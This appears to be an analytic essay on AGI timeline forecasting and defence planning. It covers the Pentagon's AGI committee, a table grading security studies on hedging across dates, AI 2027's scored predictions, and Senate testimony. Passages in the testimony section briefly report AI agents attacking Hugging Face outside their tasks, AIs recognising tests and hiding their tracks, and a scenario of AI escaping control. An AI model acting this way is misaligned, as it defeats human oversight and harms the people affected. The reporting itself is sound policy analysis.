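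In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) doubt that the law guarantees serious work from the committee. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own and required it to meet only once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before the report is due. Busy members may hand the job to subordinates who avoid the difficult disagreements. In March a senator asked the Pentagon for a briefing on its plans, but as of 30 June no public document showed whether the committee existed. The Pentagon didn't have to announce it, so the lack of a public record isn't strong evidence either way.

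The law's deadlines fit forecasts of AGI in the 2030s much better than forecasts of AGI by the end of 2027. The committee expires on the last day of 2027, and Lifland and colleagues give AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving by then. If they are right, the Pentagon may lose its committee on AGI just as AGI appears. If AGI instead arrives in the 2030–2040 window from RAND's European study, the committee would finish its work at least two years before AGI arrives, and the armed forces would have some time to act on it. According to Basumallik and colleagues, another section of the same law requires a team to assess the Pentagon's major AI systems by January 2028. Congress probably wasn't thinking about AGI forecasts when it picked these deadlines.

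The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Pat Harrigan offered in June as a proposal for the 2027 act, would go further by creating an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" inside the Pentagon. Its staff would define tiers of AGI, run war games, write a response plan for each kind of crisis and look for gaps in the department's legal powers. A separate team would maintain estimates of when China's military AI programmes will reach particular capabilities. The initiative would therefore combine crisis games like RAND's with some of the forecasting that those games leave out.

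### Which documents hedge?

A reasonable test of whether a document hedges across dates has four parts, though no standard test exists. The document should give a range of years or the odds of AGI by some date, include an early case and a late case, explain what officials should do differently in each, and name signposts that would show which case they are in. The table applies this test to the main security studies, the Foreign Affairs plan by Sullivan and Feldman, and the Pentagon's legal mandate.

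| Work | Range or odds | Early and late cases | Actions and signposts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and Feldman | None | AI accelerates or plateaus, with no years | Different plans for each world; signals to track | Passes in part |
| Centre for Future Generations | Years stipulated, no odds | Scenarios from an AI winter to an AGI claim in 2027 | Readers test their own plans; nine questions separate the scenarios | Passes in part |
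| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Possible within five years, no odds | Five paths to 2030 | Governments should prepare for the full range | Passes in part |
| Negele and colleagues | 2030 to 2040, or earlier | One window | Prepare for near-term AGI; limits that might slow AI | Passes in part |
| Federation of American Scientists | Other people's estimates | None | The same no-regret measures for any date; proposes signposts | Passes in part |
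| Section 1535 (AGORA) | Left to the committee | "Multiple time horizons" | Left to the committee | Passes in part until the report appears |
| Pavel and colleagues | None | None | Broad priorities for any date | Doesn't pass |
| RAND's crisis games | 12 to 18 months ahead, stipulated | Early only | Responses to one crisis, itself a signpost | Doesn't pass |
| CNAS, *Superpowers and AGI* | None | Four undated phases | Choices for each phase | Doesn't pass |
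| Special Competitive Studies Project | "This year" (2025) | Early only | Large programmes at once | Doesn't pass |

The most serious omission is the early and late cases, because without them a document can't set out what officials should do differently in each. Sullivan and Feldman come closest to passing the whole test because they have something like both cases and attach plans and signals to them. Adding rough years for the two ends of their first question would supply most of what is missing.

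The documents that fail do so for different reasons. The Special Competitive Studies Project committed to a date and made no provision for being wrong. Pavel and colleagues and CNAS openly declined to commit to one. Neither group claimed to be planning for several dates, although a reader might assume so from the variety of futures they describe.

It would be unfair to fault RAND's crisis games for failing this test, because they let participants practice responding to a crisis, which doesn't require a forecast of when it will happen. But policymakers also have to decide whether to invest in precautions this year, and more games won't settle that.

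Giving odds alone wouldn't be enough to pass either. Halstead's August range for the Automated Coder, from January 2027 to January 2050, was honest, but a defence ministry would still have to decide which programmes to start if the early date is right and which to keep if the late one is. The Pentagon's committee, whose report is due in eight weeks, is legally required to consider several horizons and, at least on paper, has members senior enough to set different priorities for each.

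## What is gained and lost by naming a year?

The Pentagon's committee could probably fulfil its duty to consider several time horizons by writing "near term" and "long term" instead of naming a year. Its members would then never have to explain a missed date, but nobody could check whether they had been right about timing, and the armed forces would have to guess which programmes to start first. Kokotajlo and colleagues did name a year in *AI 2027*, and after twenty months the results of that choice can be assessed.

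### Writing down a guess

Kokotajlo and colleagues thought claims about the future were often frustratingly vague. They tried to be concrete and quantitative, even though this meant describing only one of many possible futures. They also found that working through a whole story raised questions they hadn't considered and sometimes changed their estimates of how likely something was. To encourage people to argue with them, they planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

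Kokotajlo had already published a story about AI in August 2021 that ran up to 2026. He got many things wrong, but he foresaw sweeping controls on chip exports, $100 million training runs, and models that reason in writing before they answer, all more than a year before ChatGPT. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that someone who missed the publication date could take the story for a slightly garbled history of the years since. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he wrote it. A vaguer essay on the same themes could hardly have earned him a reputation for foresight, because readers could have checked little of it against events.

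People can also bet on a dated forecast if it comes with odds. One reader of Astral Codex Ten, who understood Alexander to give AGI a 25% chance by 2027, offered him a bet on whether office jobs would disappear. Alexander would gain $3,000 if they did and lose $1,000 if they didn't, so with a 25% chance of winning he would break even on average. Even a bet on AGI itself would be awkward, because someone who expects superintelligence to upend the economy may not have much use for $3,000 afterwards.

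A forecast that names a year is much harder to judge if it gives no probability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* forecasts that Anthropic's prediction will have clearly failed by the middle of 2027, but can't establish how likely Anthropic thought it was. Some of the company's statements suggest more than 50%, and others sound less sure. A miss would be a serious error if Anthropic meant 80%, but the most likely outcome if it meant 20%.

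### How *AI 2027* has scored

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions *AI 2027* made for 2025. For each prediction they could measure, they estimated how fast real progress was compared with the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached that value by October. It took about six months instead of two, so by a simple calculation its pace was a third of what was predicted.

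They averaged the results by category and got between 58% and 66%, which they summarized as roughly 65%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They decided against this because seven of the 15 were about computing power, and they were more interested in what AI could do. Their choice lowered their own grade, so they can't have made it to flatter themselves. Still, the grade is rough, because it could have been anything from 58% to 84%.

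They then used the grade to adjust the scenario's dates. In the story, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by the grade, 0.65, gives 32 and 51 months, which moves the same events to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so they moved the dates again, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. RAND's eight futures can't be adjusted this way because they have no dates.

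Individual predictions missed in both directions, as the table shows. The time horizon comes from the forecasting model published with the scenario rather than from the story.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
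| Leading company's advantage over its US rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
| China consolidates its AI projects by mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it | Lifland and colleagues |
| China's distance behind the best US models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 4 months | Lifland and colleagues |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion | Todd |
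| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | About 3 working weeks | 6 hours seemed on track in October | Todd |

Critics objected to the 65% almost at once. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, pointed out that by the AI Futures Project's own estimate, AI's help to researchers was only 17% of what the project had predicted. It argued that the overall grade mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which have less to do with AI's usefulness in the real world. One author replied that the revenue of AI companies had since overtaken the scenario. The AI Futures Project said the 17% was arguably too harsh. The team had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025, before METR found that AI tools were slowing some programmers down, so later progress had to make up for that overestimate. This explains the low grade, but the overestimate was still an error.

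In August, Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise may come from dropping some old predictions. These included the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which they had predicted badly, but also the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been accurate. Their biggest error was now about public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey they had chosen to measure it. They were fairly pleased with the section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", and less so with the one on mid-2026, in which China starts to take AI seriously.

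The METR report that moved so many forecasts in November also changes the grade. Lifland and colleagues read it as showing that AI's contribution to the speed of research had gone from far behind the scenario to five months ahead of it. Some of this swing must come from measuring different things, because the February grade used the team's own estimate of uplift, while the November figure came from METR's access to Anthropic's internal data. The swing also reflects how little anyone outside the companies knew about uplift in February.

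Progress is currently behind *AI 2027*'s forecast on time horizons, the measure forecasters have used most, but ahead of it on revenue and probably on AI's help with research. METR's November figure of about a working week is much closer to the model's three weeks than Todd's six hours is, but METR's headline horizons are for a 50% success rate, which is easier to reach than the model's. Todd compared *AI 2027* with forecasts by experts, superforecasters and company leaders, and ranks it among the most accurate.

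None of this tests the part of the story people remember, in which AI escapes human control. Lifland said on AXRP that the team had put the chance of AIs adopting the particular goals in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%. A roughly correct forecast of OpenAI's revenue is no reason to raise that estimate.

### Doomsday, delayed

Many readers took the year in the scenario's title as a firm prediction. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic on the forum LessWrong predicted in 2025 that AI would not substantially speed up software projects, outperform most programmers or take a large number of jobs. The sceptic also said the scenario was wrong to claim that by July 2027 AI would make a game of 2025 quality in a month. One of the scenario's authors replied in the comments that the whole team expected timelines longer than 2027, and asked by what year the sceptic would put the chance of a superhuman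 coder at 50%.

It was a fair question, and the exchange is close to what *AI 2027* was meant to prompt, since both sides made predictions that people can check. But the sceptic's misunderstanding was excusable, because the title makes it easy to think the scenario is about what will happen in 2027.

In November 2025 Kokotajlo publicly agreed that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and gave his own date as around 2030, with lots of uncertainty. After his group released its new model at the end of December, the press reported that he had delayed his prediction of humanity's destruction. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called him a "Leading AI Doomsayer". The worst of the stories, Inc.'s *AI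 Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), claimed that he had predicted the end of the world for April 2027 and now expected superintelligence in 2034, although superintelligence doesn't exist in the scenario until December 2027.

On 27 January, the AI Futures Project published a correction saying that Inc., the Guardian and the Daily Mirror had wrongly implied the team was confident about 2027. It also said that several outlets had compared an old mode with new medians, the confusion described earlier. These outlets had also attributed a forecast to Kokotajlo that the group's website generated from Lifland's settings. The group has since changed the website to show Kokotajlo's.

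Journalists were right that Kokotajlo had changed his mind, but they overstated how much. His median for AGI had moved by two or three years, and a reader of the Inc. story would have thought it was about seven. The story was also soon out of date, because by April his dates were getting earlier again, and in November his group again thought that AI would probably surpass the best human researchers in 2027.

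The group announced this under the title "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The post is more careful, since it includes a condition about slowdowns and its authors' range of odds. But the title could easily lead to another round of bad headlines, and this time the authors would deserve more of the blame.

### Can a thriller be a forecast?

Gary Marcus objects to more than the title of *AI 2027*. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he calls the scenario "undeniably vivid" and compares its prose to a thriller. *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast* summarizes his main complaint, which is that the scenario looks like rigorous research but lacks the framework of probabilities that a serious forecast needs. Vivid detail makes a story feel more believable without making it more likely, so readers who thought the events were probable may have been responding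 to the writing.

The authors can reply that they published numerical forecasts alongside the story and have since put out full probability distributions. But they added the note about their later medians to the scenario's opening page only in November 2025, more than seven months after its launch. Marcus's complaint is therefore a fairly good description of what most people read, though a weak one of the whole project. He notes that even Vice President Vance claims to have read *AI 2027*, but Vance probably spent less time on the appendices than on the story.

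Marcus has also made a confident prediction. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast the kind of progress in mathematics that AI has since made, and according to Todd, Marcus dismissed this as "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. This shows that sceptics need to give dates and odds as much as alarmed forecasters do, though it doesn't answer Marcus's objection to storytelling. If he had given Schmidt's forecast a 10% chance, people could now treat his prediction as an ordinary miss.

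### The price of leaving it out

An author who names no year can't get the year wrong, which protects the scenario from bad headlines, but the author also learns nothing about timing from events. Todd, by contrast, learned a lot from his mistakes. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He later found that he had often set his forecasts about halfway between the slow trend from before 2024 and the faster one that followed. He had fixed this by the end of 2025, and his forecasts became more accurate.

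When a paper gives dates, outsiders can also check it without the author's help. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grades eight of Aschenbrenner's major predictions. Three were on track, two were open, two were too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, was clearly wrong. The grader wrote down in advance what evidence would change each verdict.

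Claims without dates can be useful and even testable. RAND argues that a country or company that loses the race to develop advanced AI might later overtake the winner if it handles AI's risks better. Researchers could look for evidence of this among companies today, and the claim would matter whether AGI arrived in 2028 or 2045. But an official can't use it to decide which precautions to pay for this year, which was the only decision to make in the three-year power-grid programme discussed earlier.

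Security analysts can reasonably object to naming a year because a missed date can discredit a sound warning. Suppose an agency tells ministers that AI will be able to shut down hospitals by 2027, but AI only gains that ability in 2030. The agency was right about the danger and its warning could have saved lives, but by 2029 ministers may have stopped listening. A career government analyst has more to lose from this than a small research group that can explain its mistake on its blog. An early date could also do harm if other countries believe it. Mitre's worry that countries may act on their beliefs about AGI applies to published forecasts too, since a rival that expects to lose the race in 2027 has a reason to do something drastic in 2026.

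Kokotajlo's experience is some evidence that a forecaster can remain influential after a date slips, because he testified to the US Senate eight months after January's doomsday stories. But he was also lucky that AI had sped up in the meantime and that several rogue-AI incidents had given senators a reason to listen. If progress had slowed in 2026, most politicians might well have heard nothing more of him after January.

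### Addressing the Senate

*Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) is the text of a five-minute speech to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. In it, Kokotajlo says that AI companies are trying to automate the whole process of AI research. His team thinks they could succeed "any year now", and he personally guesses a 50% chance that they will by the end of 2028.

He spent the rest of the speech explaining why this would be dangerous. People would go from managing AIs to something like sitting on the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would depend on AI-written explanations of what the company was doing. AIs increasingly recognize when someone is testing them and are becoming good enough at hacking to cover their tracks, and researchers are losing the ability to follow the AIs' reasoning. His example was a recent attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models,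 by about a thousand AI agents acting outside their assigned tasks.

He then asked companies to let outsiders see far more, since METR had been able to investigate only one of several such incidents and had six days on the premises. He also asked the government to push companies to use less of their computing power for automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic devote about half of theirs to AI research and development, and suggested 10% as an example of a lower figure.

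Greater openness would be useful whatever the date. Kokotajlo needed a date to argue for a fivefold cut in research computing, a much bigger request, because a senator who expected automated AI research in 2045 would have little reason to grant it now. Mitre had asked senators in 2025 to imagine a breakthrough in "the next few years". That hypothetical was enough to support Mitre's main recommendations, which were that the government learn, experiment and make contingency plans.

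Other witnesses have given the Senate reasons to act that don't depend on when AGI arrives. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) describes testifying at the same hearing as Kokotajlo. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies whether AIs deceive people, and he points to measurements of what AI can already do. When researchers asked Claude to speed up the code for training a small model, it made the code 3 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. This makes the problem feel urgent without a forecast, but senators have to extend the trend themselves. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) had told another Senate committee in June that he would concentrate on competition with China and the importance of export controls. That approach lets lawmakers start from a rivalry that already exists, whatever they think about AGI.

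Kokotajlo changed his date in less than six weeks. By 10 November he thought that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, about a year earlier than he had told the senators. The senators can see exactly what changed and ask him why, which would be impossible if he had said "soon". But the official record still has the old date, and a busy senator may keep quoting it.

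### Odds by year

Forecasters can keep most of the benefits of naming a year by publishing odds for each of several years, revising them on a schedule and keeping the old versions publicly available. The AI Futures Project now does roughly this. After its January correction, it planned to revise its forecasts every quarter, and it subtitled its April update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The next update was delayed until August because the team was busy with *AI 2040*. A routine revision should be harder to report as a humiliating retreat, but the schedule is too new to be sure.

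Forecasters can grade probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2028, a forecaster who gave a 35% chance of arrival by then will score 0.12, and one who gave 65% will score 0.42. If it has arrived, the two scores will swap. This is less harsh than declaring one forecaster wrong, and it addresses much of the security analysts' worry about missed dates.

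Giving a probability also creates a new problem, because a forecaster who always says 50% is never badly wrong. One event is far too few to tell good judgment from luck, so forecasters also need to answer many shorter-range questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey that asked such questions about benchmarks, revenue and other measures, and that its organizers repeated for 2026. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, respondents overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score at the end of 2025, expecting 88% when it was 81%, but underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

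Security institutes could adopt this without turning their scenario writers into forecasters. RAND already runs the forecasting programme whose leaderboard Lifland tops. It could print its forecasters' odds for a few milestones beside each scenario, with the dates of the estimate and the next revision, and the scenario would still be about what to do. Officials who think any single probability is falsely precise could look at the spread between forecasters instead. A spread as wide as the one in August would be a reason not to build a plan around the median.

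Publishing odds won't stop journalists from picking out one year. The Guardian ran its story even though the AI Futures Project had already added its note about medians. It would help to leave the year out of the title and give odds for an early and a late year in the first sentence, such as "a one-in-ten chance by 2027 and even odds by 2030". However, *AI 2027* would have had a much duller title without the year, and a vice president might not have read it.
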